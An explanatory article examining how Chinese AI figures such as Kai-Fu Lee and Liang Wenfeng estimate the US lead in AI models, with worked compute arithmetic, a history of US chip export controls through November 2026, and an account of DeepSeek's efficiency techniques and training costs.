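# Chinese estimates of the US lead in AI, and chips as the limit on catching up

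## What a gap between models means, and which chips China cannot buy

Since 2024, the heads of several Chinese AI laboratories, along with investors and analysts close to the Chinese state, have estimated how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. Most of them say Chinese laboratories are held back by US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and leave the laboratories with much less computing power than their American rivals.

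The estimates from 2026 look hard to reconcile. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's China business and then founded the model company 01.AI, puts the US lead at about six months. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the laboratory DeepSeek, told investors it was one to two years. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University and a founder of the model company Zhipu AI, thinks the gap may be widening. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models when he gave his view, has also commented, as have Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, and Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax. None of the six is neutral. A laboratory head who wants more chips has a reason to stress the shortage, and anyone raising money has a reason to sound close to the lead.

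Still, Lee, Liang and Tang could all be right, because people use the word "gap" for several different quantities.

### Months behind, or weaker on the day

A *lag* is the time between an American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model reaching it. A *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the best American and the best Chinese model on the same day. The capability gap can grow while the lag stays the same. Suppose ability rises by 10 points a year on some scale in both countries, with China six months behind. The best American model is then 5 points ahead. If progress doubles to 20 points a year in both countries and the lag stays at six months, the capability gap will be 10 points once both have reached the faster pace. Lee's six months and Tang's widening gap could therefore both be true.

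A lag also can't be measured until a Chinese model matches the American one. For the newest American models, the time since release is only a lower limit. Measured lags therefore describe the past, and any estimate of how far behind China is now is partly a forecast. Someone who expects the chip shortage to hurt the next generation of models more will give a bigger number than someone looking at the last generation, even if they agree on every fact so far.

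The measured gap also depends on which models are compared. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, and it may exist for months before the public sees it. If an American company uses a new model internally for four months before release, and a Chinese laboratory matches it six months after release, an outsider counts a lag of six months and an employee of the American company counts ten. If the Chinese laboratory also delays releasing its own model, the true lag is shorter than it appears from the release dates. Outsiders can inspect Chinese models more easily because many Chinese developers publish open weights, the internal numbers that let anyone run the model.

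Estimates of the gap also depend on whether the speaker means the best Chinese model or an ordinary one. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). On the definitions above, one such model is enough to set the lag for the whole country, even if most other Chinese models are well behind it. Estimates also vary by field. Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025) reports that Lee told Reuters in March 2025 that China was about three months behind in "some of the core technologies" and ahead in some specific areas.

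Benchmarks are an unreliable guide to how well a model works in practice. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, told DW that a model trained by distillation, meaning on the outputs of another model, can get great test scores without having learned as much as those scores suggest. She still credited most of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist also interviewed by DW, thinks the remaining gap hardly matters commercially. By his figures, 98% of customers wouldn't find a difference of 1 or 2% worth paying 10 to 20 times more for. So the gap may barely matter to a company that wants a customer-service bot, but matter a lot to a scientist with a problem at the limit of what any model can do.

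The best evidence on K3 is probably Moonshot's own technical report, because the company had every commercial reason to claim parity. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, points out in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that the report concedes K3 lags behind the strongest closed American models overall.

### Where a laboratory's chips go

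*Compute* means the processing power available to a laboratory, or the amount of calculation it uses for a task. Laboratories use compute for *training*, which builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters), and for *inference*, which runs the finished model for users. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters, called *active parameters*, for any one piece of text. The number of active parameters largely determines how much compute inference takes, so a very large model can still need fairly little compute to run.

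A hypothetical laboratory owns 6,000 H800s and 24,000 H20s, two chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total processing power. The H800 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 6,000 H800s count as 6,000. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, a later chip whose raw calculating speed equals the H100's. At that rate the 24,000 H20s count as 4,000, and the laboratory has 10,000 H100-equivalents in all.

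It wants to train a model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six calculations per active parameter per token:

6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ calculations

An H100 in a large cluster might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice. The run would therefore take about 15 billion chip-seconds, or 174,000 chip-days, and 3,000 chips would finish it in 58 days.

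Inference takes about two calculations per active parameter for each token, or 100 billion calculations per token here. Chips are less efficient at serving users than at training because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. At an assumed 10¹⁴ calculations a second, each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second. If users ask for 300 million answers a day at 1,000 tokens each, the laboratory needs nearly 3,500 chips running around the clock.

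The remaining chips go to research experiments, which are mostly smaller training runs that staff use to test ideas before committing to a big one. An experiment at a hundredth of the size of the final run takes about 1,740 chip-days, so 3,500 spare chips allow two experiments a day. The table shows how quickly this number can change.

| Use of chips (in H100-equivalents) | Laboratory with 10,000 | Same laboratory, twice the traffic | Rival with 100,000 |
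|---|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 3,500 | 7,000 | 3,500 |
| Final training run | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Research experiments | 3,500 | 0 | 93,500 |

When a laboratory can't buy more chips, a popular product takes chips away from training and research. If traffic doubles, the laboratory has to turn users away, slow the training run or give up the experiments that make the next model better.

The last column matters for interpreting the numbers that Chinese speakers give. The *compute ratio*, Chinese compute divided by American compute, is one to ten here. Yet the rival has almost 27 times as many chips for experiments, because it uses the same number for serving users and training but has a much larger stock. A real American company would serve more people and train a bigger model, which would reduce the advantage, perhaps by a lot. But a compute ratio alone is a poor guide to how much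 research two laboratories can do, because it leaves out how much of each stock is busy answering users.

Better methods can substitute for chips up to a point. If the smaller laboratory found a way to train the same model with half as much computation, its 3,000 chips would finish in 29 days, as if it had 6,000. *Effective compute* is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it.

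H100-equivalents also hide differences between chips, because they measure only raw computing power. Nvidia gave the H800 slower connections to other chips, which is a handicap when thousands of them have to train one model together. The H20 is worth more for serving users than the one-sixth in the example, because its memory is fast relative to its computing speed.

### The export controls since October 2022

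Nvidia made the H800 and the H20 only because of US export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces the controls, began restricting sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100 and of equipment for making advanced chips in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which stayed under the legal limit because the links between chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

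A year later the Bureau closed that loophole. The changes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023. The limit now depended on "total processing performance" (roughly, trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number) and on that performance per unit of chip area. Slowing down the links no longer kept a chip under the limit, so the H800 became restricted. Exporters of certain chips just below the new limit had to notify the government, while chips for consumer uses were exempt, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Bureau also began to require licences for sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License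 Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement on 31 May 2026, possibly because some exporters had missed or ignored it.

Nvidia responded with the H20. Each rule took time to write, and the industry could often see it coming. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese firms may have used the warning to stockpile chips. A Chinese laboratory's stock is therefore a mixture of chips that were legal in different years, which is why the invented laboratory above owns two kinds.

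In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) extended the export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. This affects the chips China makes more than the chips it buys. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts regard this memory as a key chokepoint for Chinese chip production, including Huawei's Ascend line, the main Chinese substitute for Nvidia's products. Cai thinks Washington's focus shifted in these years from who might obtain a technology to what limits China's AI capability.

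US policy then changed several times. In January 2025, its last month, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Separately, on 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). By August the government had reversed itself and approved H20 sales in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. Chinese regulators then raised security concerns about the chip.

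The H200, a more powerful chip, followed a similar course. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that China could buy it. In return, the US government would receive a 25% fee. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes how this works. The chips are made in Taiwan, enter the United States for a security review, incur a 25% import tariff, and are then exported to China. US law forbids charging a fee in connection with an export licence, so it is debatable whether the arrangement is legal.

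The licensing half of the arrangement took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then the Bureau had reviewed H200 applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice comes close to a ban. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now judge each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 on total processing performance and moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

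- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received.
- No American customer may face a delay because of the exports.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that barred parties don't get access remotely.

Chips above the two technical limits remain under the presumption of denial. These include Nvidia's top Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200. American laboratories have been buying Blackwell chips while Chinese laboratories argued over the H200.

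Few chips reached China after the US permitted sales. On 24 February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July another Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, spoke of a "very small quantity", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

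On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips from the H200's family to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason, but a likely one is that the Chinese government has restricted H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

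The figure of 600,000 calls for caution, because $2.4 billion spread over that many chips is $4,000 each, and an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either most of the stockpile came from sales outside that quarter's total or the count is too high. The figure of 10,000 per company is easier to believe, and it is still significant, since it equals the whole stock of the laboratory in the example. By late 2026, Beijing as well as American law was keeping H200s out of Chinese data centres, so a Chinese executive who blames the chip shortage on Washington alone is leaving out part of the cause.

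The newest rule covers chips that Chinese companies use without owning. A company in Beijing can rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, without any restricted hardware entering China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments in this way. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the main test. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. Sites that share work over a network can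 count as one data centre.

An H200 scores about 15,800 on that scale, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. The hypothetical laboratory's final training run would take about 230 days on 760 chips, compared with 58 days on the 3,000 it had set aside. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips overseas for experiments or a modest service without triggering the new requirement, but hardly enough to train a leading model at a competitive speed.

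The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It also formally removes most of the January 2025 rule, which the government had never enforced. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The terms could still change, since the Bureau is taking public comments until 19 January.

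## Kai-Fu Lee's estimates from 2024 to 2026

Kai-Fu Lee has estimated the US lead in AI at least nine times since September 2024, but he has rarely measured the same thing twice, so it is hard to see a trend in his estimates.

In September 2024 Lee told a private equity conference that the top Chinese companies' language models were about six to nine months behind their American counterparts, and that less advanced Chinese models might trail by about 15 months, NBC DFW reported. In March 2025 he told Reuters that the gap was three months in some core technologies. The earlier gap of six to nine months had meant being "behind in everything", he said in the interview carried by Free Malaysia Today, so part of the drop reflects the narrower scope of the later estimate.

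That June, he said on Hong Kong television that ChatGPT usually had the new ideas first, but that DeepSeek "always catches up within three months or so", according to the transcript in Chan's *Lee: Attracting entrepreneurship around AI most important for HK* (2025). In November 2025 he told Bloomberg that China trailed by three to six months in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. He added that he had been saying so for a year and a half, according to the transcript that the blogger mvark (2025) published as *Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*. He had given his figure of six to nine months during that same period, so his recollection was slightly inaccurate.

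Lee's estimates then rose. Early in 2026, Eleanor Olcott of the Financial Times suggested to him that the consensus put the US lead at six to 12 months. He replied that DeepSeek had cut the gap to about three months and that Google's Gemini had since lengthened it to perhaps 12. In the full text, which he republished on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), he said he expected the gap to keep shrinking and growing, "perhaps with six months as a midpoint". Later that year, in Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, he estimated it at six to nine months.

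Lee also told Bloomberg's Mishal Husain in 2026 that the gap was about six months, down from three to four years when ChatGPT launched. He described Chinese open models as offering the best performance of six months ago at a third of the price, according to 凤凰网's *李开复重磅发声* (2026), a summary of the interview published on the Chinese news site Phoenix on 4 September. By November his estimate was six to 12 months, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*. He gave the Japanese newspaper Nikkei the same range, according to 凤凰网's *李开复谈中美AI* (2026), published on 7 December.

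| Date | What Lee compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Top Chinese and American language models | 6–9 |
| March 2025 | Some core technologies | 3 |
| June 2025 | DeepSeek and ChatGPT | about 3 |
| November 2025 | Foundation models in general | 3–6 |
| Early 2026 | Chinese models and the leader, Gemini | perhaps 12 |
| During 2026 (Capgemini) | Chinese and American models in general | 6–9 |
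| By September 2026 | Chinese and American models in general | about 6 |
| November 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and those of the biggest American companies | 6–12 |
| December 2026 | AI performance in general | 6–12 |

Lee's latest estimate of the US lead is higher than his first. Leaving out the two 2025 estimates that covered only part of the field makes the dip in between smaller, but the estimates still don't decline overall.

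Lee is still right that the gap has narrowed over a longer period. If China was three to four years behind when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, its best models then matched American ones from between late 2018 and late 2019. By September 2024, when China was six to nine months behind, its best models matched American ones from around the start of that year. Chinese laboratories had therefore covered between four and just over five years of American progress in 22 months. From September 2024 to November 2026, taking the middle of each range, they covered about 24 months of American progress in 26 months. On Lee's numbers, the gap narrowed before he gave the first estimate in the table, and the two countries have moved at about the same speed since.

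The swings in between probably have a lot to do with timing. Lee gave the three-month estimate shortly after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and the 12-month estimate shortly after Google released Gemini 3.

The jump to 12 months is also too fast if the lag means how long ago the best American model was only as good as the best Chinese model is now. Even if Chinese progress stopped, that lag would grow by only one month per month, so the three to six months of November 2025 could have become at most ten by March 2026. Either the November figure was too low or, more likely, the 12 months was a forecast of how long a Chinese laboratory would need to match Gemini. The safest estimate to take from Lee is six to nine months, with no clear trend since 2024.

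### Why the followers stay close

Lee told the Financial Times that most breakthroughs in AI research come from the United States because it has most of the top researchers and vast amounts of computing power. But he argued that following is easier than leading, just as the second country to put a man on the moon has an easier job than the first because it knows it can be done. In his account, Chinese teams may reverse-engineer an American model, distil it, work out the principles behind it, or find a different route to the same result.

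Chinese companies also learn from each other. When one publishes a model's weights, the others examine the model and build on it. Lee often compares the Chinese companies to a study group, and the American ones to geniuses who each want to win the Nobel Prize. He also considers DeepSeek's efficient use of chips a real Chinese advance, and told Reuters that China had pulled ahead in infrastructure software engineering, the work of getting large numbers of chips to run a model well.

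This explains why the lag is short, and also why it doesn't reach zero, since a company that waits for someone else's breakthrough can't be first. Lee seems comfortable with that. VentureBeat reported that in a talk in October 2025 he predicted the US would keep its substantial lead in cutting-edge research while China came to dominate consumer AI and robotics. A year later he was still calling the US "way ahead" on breakthroughs. Chinese companies could be only six months behind in finished models and still depend heavily on American ideas.

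How much a six-month lead matters depends on whether the first company to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities, would crush all the others. Lee told Capgemini that this was unlikely, though not impossible. In a talk for Stanford's US-Asia Technology Management Center, *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025), he imagined that Google might reach AGI first and DeepSeek fourth, ahead of Elon Musk's xAI, but that nearly all the leading companies would get there within six to 12 months. He asked what the point of spending a trillion dollars to be first would be in that case.

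Lee expects the AI market to look more like the phone market. He compares American AI to the iPhone, which is expensive and extremely profitable, and Chinese AI to Android, which is nearly as good, much cheaper and used by far more people. He told Capgemini that Chinese models can cost a sixth to a tenth as much as American ones, a bigger discount than the two-thirds he mentioned to Bloomberg. Either discount would matter a lot in India or in China itself.

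In the same interview, Lee said that American companies' revenue pays for more compute, which leads to better models. This weakens the analogy, because that revenue might widen the American lead, whereas Apple's profits never made Android phones fall further behind in any way most users cared about.

### Money before chips

Lee thinks Chinese companies train with little compute mainly because they have little money, and he doesn't treat chips as the binding limit on Chinese AI. In *Kai-Fu Lee*, a collection of his remarks on the site CEOInterviews.AI, he says these companies raised less than 10% of what the American giants did, so they tried to train with less than 10% of the compute. He admits there that he once thought the export controls might work, since training takes so many chips.

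His fullest answer came in the Stanford talk, where he discussed training and inference separately. The controls stop Chinese companies from building the largest training clusters, but he thought those companies wouldn't want to pay for them anyway. He called the controls "a nuisance" for a company with a billion dollars to spend. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, can get round them by training in another country. Inference is the larger workload, and Chinese chips can handle it, though not very cheaply. He rated Chinese chips much lower for training, saying that most can't do it well and that even Huawei's are well behind Nvidia's.

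Lee has described the controls differently on different occasions. In March 2025 he called them a "double-edged sword" because they caused short-term trouble but forced Chinese engineers to innovate. He used the same phrase to Capgemini in 2026 and added that it was too early to judge. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that year he said the controls had "failed". In November he called it a misconception that they are the main reason Chinese companies build models that need less computing power, although Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports him saying that they shaped the companies' strategy. These statements are consistent if the controls are a real but secondary cause.

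The best evidence for this view comes from before the US export controls. Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy as many Nvidia chips as they could afford, but few bought many for language models. Lee says he went on "a crusade" to persuade them to do so, but the large companies saw no clear profit in it and venture capital funds couldn't afford it. As he remembers it, the first buyer of a thousand chips for this purpose was a government-backed institute in Beijing. The controls were only a month old in November 2022, so they can't explain a gap of three or four years at that time.

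Chips could explain much more of the gap now. Large Chinese internet companies bought thousands of H200s in 2026, which they would not have done if they lacked only money. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access has also made it harder to train models abroad. If Lee is right that Chinese chips are poor at training, a Chinese laboratory that raised $50 billion would soon be limited by chips. His argument works best for smaller companies, and only while they are short of money.

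The effects of money and chips are hard to separate, because investors have less reason to put billions into a laboratory that can't legally buy the chips. Some of what Lee calls frugality may therefore be an effect of the export controls.

Lee's figures for how much less China spends also need careful reading, because they vary more than his estimates of its lag. He told Bloomberg that DeepSeek might have 1 to 3% of its American rivals' computing power. He told Nikkei that it had developed a model covering nine-tenths of uses at about 5 to 10% of Anthropic's cost, and that Chinese investment in AI was under 10% of the American total. At Stanford he contrasted a billion dollars with a trillion, or 0.1%, mostly to make a point. The first figure is for a laboratory's chips, the second for the cost of a model, and the third for investment across a whole industry.

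The angel investor Jun Xu told Fortune (2026) that China's AI problem "isn't chips or models" but the size of the market. What AI companies can earn depends on the cost of the white-collar work their products could do, and salaries are much lower in China than in the US. Fortune puts China's software market at roughly a quarter of the American one, which is worth $237 billion. Jun Xu gave no figure for the lag, but his argument supports Lee's case because it explains why Chinese laboratories would have less money even if investors were as keen as those in the US.

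### What Lee sells

Lee's view of chips also matches his own experience. He founded 01.AI in March 2023 to build frontier models. He said at Stanford that about 14 months later it had the best-performing closed model in China, but he stopped because he saw no prospect of raising the billion dollars needed to keep competing.

01.AI now adapts other companies' open models, including DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM, and builds them into software that lets executives search and analyse their company's data. It has about 240 employees, does roughly half its business outside China and plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. Lee has based the company in Hangzhou, according to *新华访谈丨对话李开复* (2026) on 新华网, the state news agency's site. He also chairs Sinovation Ventures, the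 venture capital firm he started in 2009, which invests mainly in AI.

Lee gains when customers believe that open Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones and much cheaper, and he will gain more if investors believe it in 2027. He has less reason than the head of a laboratory to complain about chips, since 01.AI no longer trains frontier models. These interests would lead him to understate both the gap and the chip shortage, but they don't seem to have had much effect on his recent estimates of the gap, at least. His estimates from late 2026 are less flattering to Chinese models than those from 2025, and he gave the later ones while preparing to sell shares in a company that depends on those models.

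## DeepSeek in 2024 and 2025: how far efficiency can replace chips

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng doesn't share Lee's view that money matters more than chips. In July 2024 he told the Chinese business outlet Waves that money had never been a problem for his company, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. His answer fits DeepSeek better than the start-ups Lee had in mind. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything DeepSeek did and owned 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, so he had no outside investors and no plans to look for any.

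DeepSeek dealt with the shortage by getting more out of each chip. Its V2 model started a price war in China in May 2024 by charging 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Liang said this still left a small profit.

### Liang's fourfold penalty

In the same interview, Liang said he thought the best Chinese work might need twice as much compute as the best work elsewhere because of weaker model structure and training dynamics, meaning how well a model learns over the course of a run. Chinese models might also need twice as much data to learn the same amount, which would double the compute again, to four times as much in total.

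Suppose an American laboratory using the best methods does the training run from the earlier example in 58 days on 3,000 chips. By Liang's figures, a Chinese laboratory would need 12,000 chips to produce an equally good model in the same time, or 232 days with 3,000 chips.

| Gaps that remain | Compute needed | Chips for a 58-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 times | 12,000 |
| Data efficiency only | 2 times | 6,000 |
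| Structure and training dynamics only | 2 times | 6,000 |
| Neither | 1 times | 3,000 |

Closing either gap first saves 6,000 chips. Closing the other one then saves 3,000 more.

This penalty comes on top of any shortage of chips. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, treat it as a fourfold disadvantage in compute, but Liang was describing how much a Chinese laboratory got out of the compute it had. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips and a fourfold efficiency penalty would have only a fortieth of its rival's effective compute. Lifting the export controls would fix the chip shortage but not the inefficiency, at least until the laboratory had used the extra chips to run enough experiments to improve its methods.

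Liang's factors were round guesses, and he gave no measurements to support them, but they are about the right size to explain a lag of a year or more. Dario Amodei, who heads the American company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a fourfold penalty amounts to a lag of one year. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* also cites a slower rate of 1.68 times a year, which his team estimated in 2020 for better algorithms alone. At that rate, the lag is 2.7 years.

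Liang said people in China often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but he thought "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". Most Chinese companies copied the structure of Llama, Meta's open model, which he considered two generations behind the frontier in training efficiency and running costs. He didn't think a lack of capital explained this, since companies like ByteDance and Tencent made plenty of money. He said they lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people to invent things. Unlike Lee, who is happy for China to be a fast follower, Liang thought a country that only followed would always be behind.

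### How V3 and R1 saved compute

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on 20 January 2025. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its design, called *mixture of experts*, splits much of the model into blocks called experts. For each token, a small router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one further expert processes every token. This lets the model store a lot of knowledge without using all of it for every token.

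In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek report that training V3 took about 250 billion calculations per token, roughly a tenth of the 2,448 billion for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The Llama model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses only some of its parameters. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces this approach to two earlier models, a Google translation model from 2020 and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral.

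The saving requires more communication, because the experts sit on different chips that must keep sending tokens to one another. This was a problem for V3, which was trained on H800s, whose links are slow. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), communication would have taken about as long as calculation. The engineers rearranged the work so that each chip could calculate on one batch while exchanging data for another. They also limited each token to at most four of the cluster's eight-chip machines.

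DeepSeek's second saving is in memory. As a model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again. These records fill up a chip's memory and limit how many users it can serve at once. V3 stores a compressed version that takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52, out of the 80 on an H800 chip.

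The engineers also did most of V3's calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed, and it halves the memory that each number takes. But 8 bits cover such a narrow range that one unusually large value can ruin the accuracy of all the others. DeepSeek therefore scaled small groups of numbers separately and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

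R1 needed a different technique, reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. DeepSeek gave the model a maths or programming problem, had it write 16 answers, and scored them automatically by comparing the result with the known solution or running the code. Training then made the better answers more likely. Each answer's score, or *advantage*, depends on how it did relative to the group:

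advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. When all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

This saves labour, because nobody has to write out model solutions, and computing power, because comparing the answers with each other removes the need to train a second network to judge them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an experimental version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American maths competition with this training alone. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, although o1 was clearly ahead on one of the programming tests.

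R1-Zero also learned to write much longer answers, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens. So the method saved compute in training but used more to answer each question. That increase matters because, according to Heim and Huang, AI companies typically used 60 to 80% of their compute to serve users even before reasoning models arrived.

### What the $5.6 million left out

Training V3 took 2,048 H800 chips about 57 days, or 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). Assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million. After R1 came out, this figure was reported worldwide, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day.

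The number of GPU hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million for a model of this kind. Recode China AI's *Inside DeepSeek-V3* gives 30.84 million for the big Llama model. That is 11 times V3's figure, close to the tenfold difference in calculations per token. Anyone can check V3's size from its published weights, but outsiders can't verify how much training data DeepSeek used.

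But the $5.576 million covers only one successful training run. DeepSeek's report says the figure excludes earlier research and the experiments that tested designs, algorithms and data. Heim and Huang add that it also excludes staff, data and infrastructure. Nor does it include R1's extra training, which took another 147,000 GPU-hours on 512 H800s, worth $294,000 at the same price per GPU-hour. DeepSeek didn't count its earlier R1 trials on a smaller model.

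Nobody outside the company knows how many chips DeepSeek had for all this other work. *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), testimony to a House committee by an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites estimates that the consulting firm SemiAnalysis based on anonymous industry sources. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s, and that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That is nearly 300 times the cost of the run. Chinese researchers and investors who met that January dismissed the claim of 50,000 modern chips and thought DeepSeek had its 10,000 old A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s.

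An A100 calculates about a third as fast as an H100. Counting an H20 as a sixth of an H100, as before, SemiAnalysis's estimate comes to about 28,000 H100-equivalents and the Chinese estimate to about 6,000. The chips in the Chinese estimate would have been enough to train V3, but would have left fewer than a thousand H800s for everything else during the run. SemiAnalysis's estimate includes 10,000 H100s, which no one could legally sell to China. If SemiAnalysis was right, DeepSeek was efficient but not especially short of chips.

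V3 also provides a rough test of Liang's fourfold penalty. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, up to ten months before V3. Because training gets cheaper every year, he reckoned that a model like V3, which he considered somewhat weaker, should have cost about an eighth as much by the end of 2024. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, an eighth is $2.5 million to $6.3 million, and a fourfold penalty would raise that to $10 million to $25 million. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million, which is 0.9 to 2.2 times the cost expected without the penalty. These inputs are loose, and Amodei runs a competitor, but they suggest that DeepSeek had removed at least one of Liang's two factors within six months. DeepSeek published its methods, so other Chinese laboratories could then copy them.

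### The Shixiang meeting of 26 January 2025

The researchers and investors who doubted the chip count met on 26 January 2025, six days after R1's release, at the invitation of Shixiang, an investment firm that grew out of Sequoia China. Several dozen people attended. *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates a summary of the discussion. Another translation, Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, stresses that the discussion was private. The summary mixes the opinions of many unnamed people, and some of those opinions conflict, so it is better evidence of the mood among Chinese specialists than of any agreed position.

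The group expected DeepSeek's success to make everyone more interested in efficiency for a while, but thought that demand for chips would stay strong and that no company had enough of them. They didn't expect R1 to make future training cheaper, and they thought DeepSeek itself might do better with 100,000 or 200,000 chips.

The group's main argument was that a follower needs only about a tenth of the leader's compute, by their estimate, because the leader has already tested the ideas that didn't work. R1 could catch up quickly because OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning models were worth building. A laboratory looking for the next idea has to run the failed experiments too. The group thought a laboratory with 10,000 chips wouldn't always beat one with 1,000 at finding new ideas, but that 100 chips would be far too few because each test would take too long.

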